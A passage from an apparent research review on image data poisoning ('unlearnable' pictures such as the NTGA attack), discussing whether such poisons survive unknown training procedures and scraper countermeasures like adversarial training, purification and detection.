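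An attacker can also use several snapshots of one surrogate, saved at different points in its training. Hapuarachchi and Xiong recommend this method, from Sizhe Chen and colleagues' *Self-Ensemble Protection* (2023), because the snapshots behave differently enough to stand in for different architectures. The attacker assumes that this variety covers the victim's model, but all the snapshots come from one training procedure, so they substitute better for unknown architectures than for an unknown procedure.

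### Does a poison that works on any architecture work with any training?

Yuan and Wu's formula averages over random initial weights, but not over changes to the training pictures. The attacker computes K, the formula's table of similarities between those pictures, from the published versions. A victim who compresses, recolours or adversarially changes them trains on different pictures, with a different K, so there was little reason to expect the poison to survive these changes.

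Attacks without a surrogate have the same problem. Synthetic noise, for example, had no effect on Hapuarachchi and Xiong's adversarially trained victim. The attacker had still assumed that the victim would train on the pictures more or less unchanged.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest strengthening the NTGA with an adversarially trained surrogate. Such a surrogate helped error-minimising noise but weakened error-maximising noise. The NTGA would also need a new formula, because the current one describes ordinary training on fixed pictures.

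The attacker might try to plan for every likely training procedure, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) targets several at once. But scrapers can use countermeasures that appear after the pictures are published, and researchers are still proposing them, as in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026). A scraper may also obtain both the original and altered versions of some pictures and learn to reverse the change. *BridgePure* (2024) argues that even limited leakage of this kind can break black-box protection.

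The scraper can often detect the poison before choosing how to train, because logistic regression fits many kinds of poisoned pictures far better than clean ones. The archive has no comparable way to find out what the scraper will choose.
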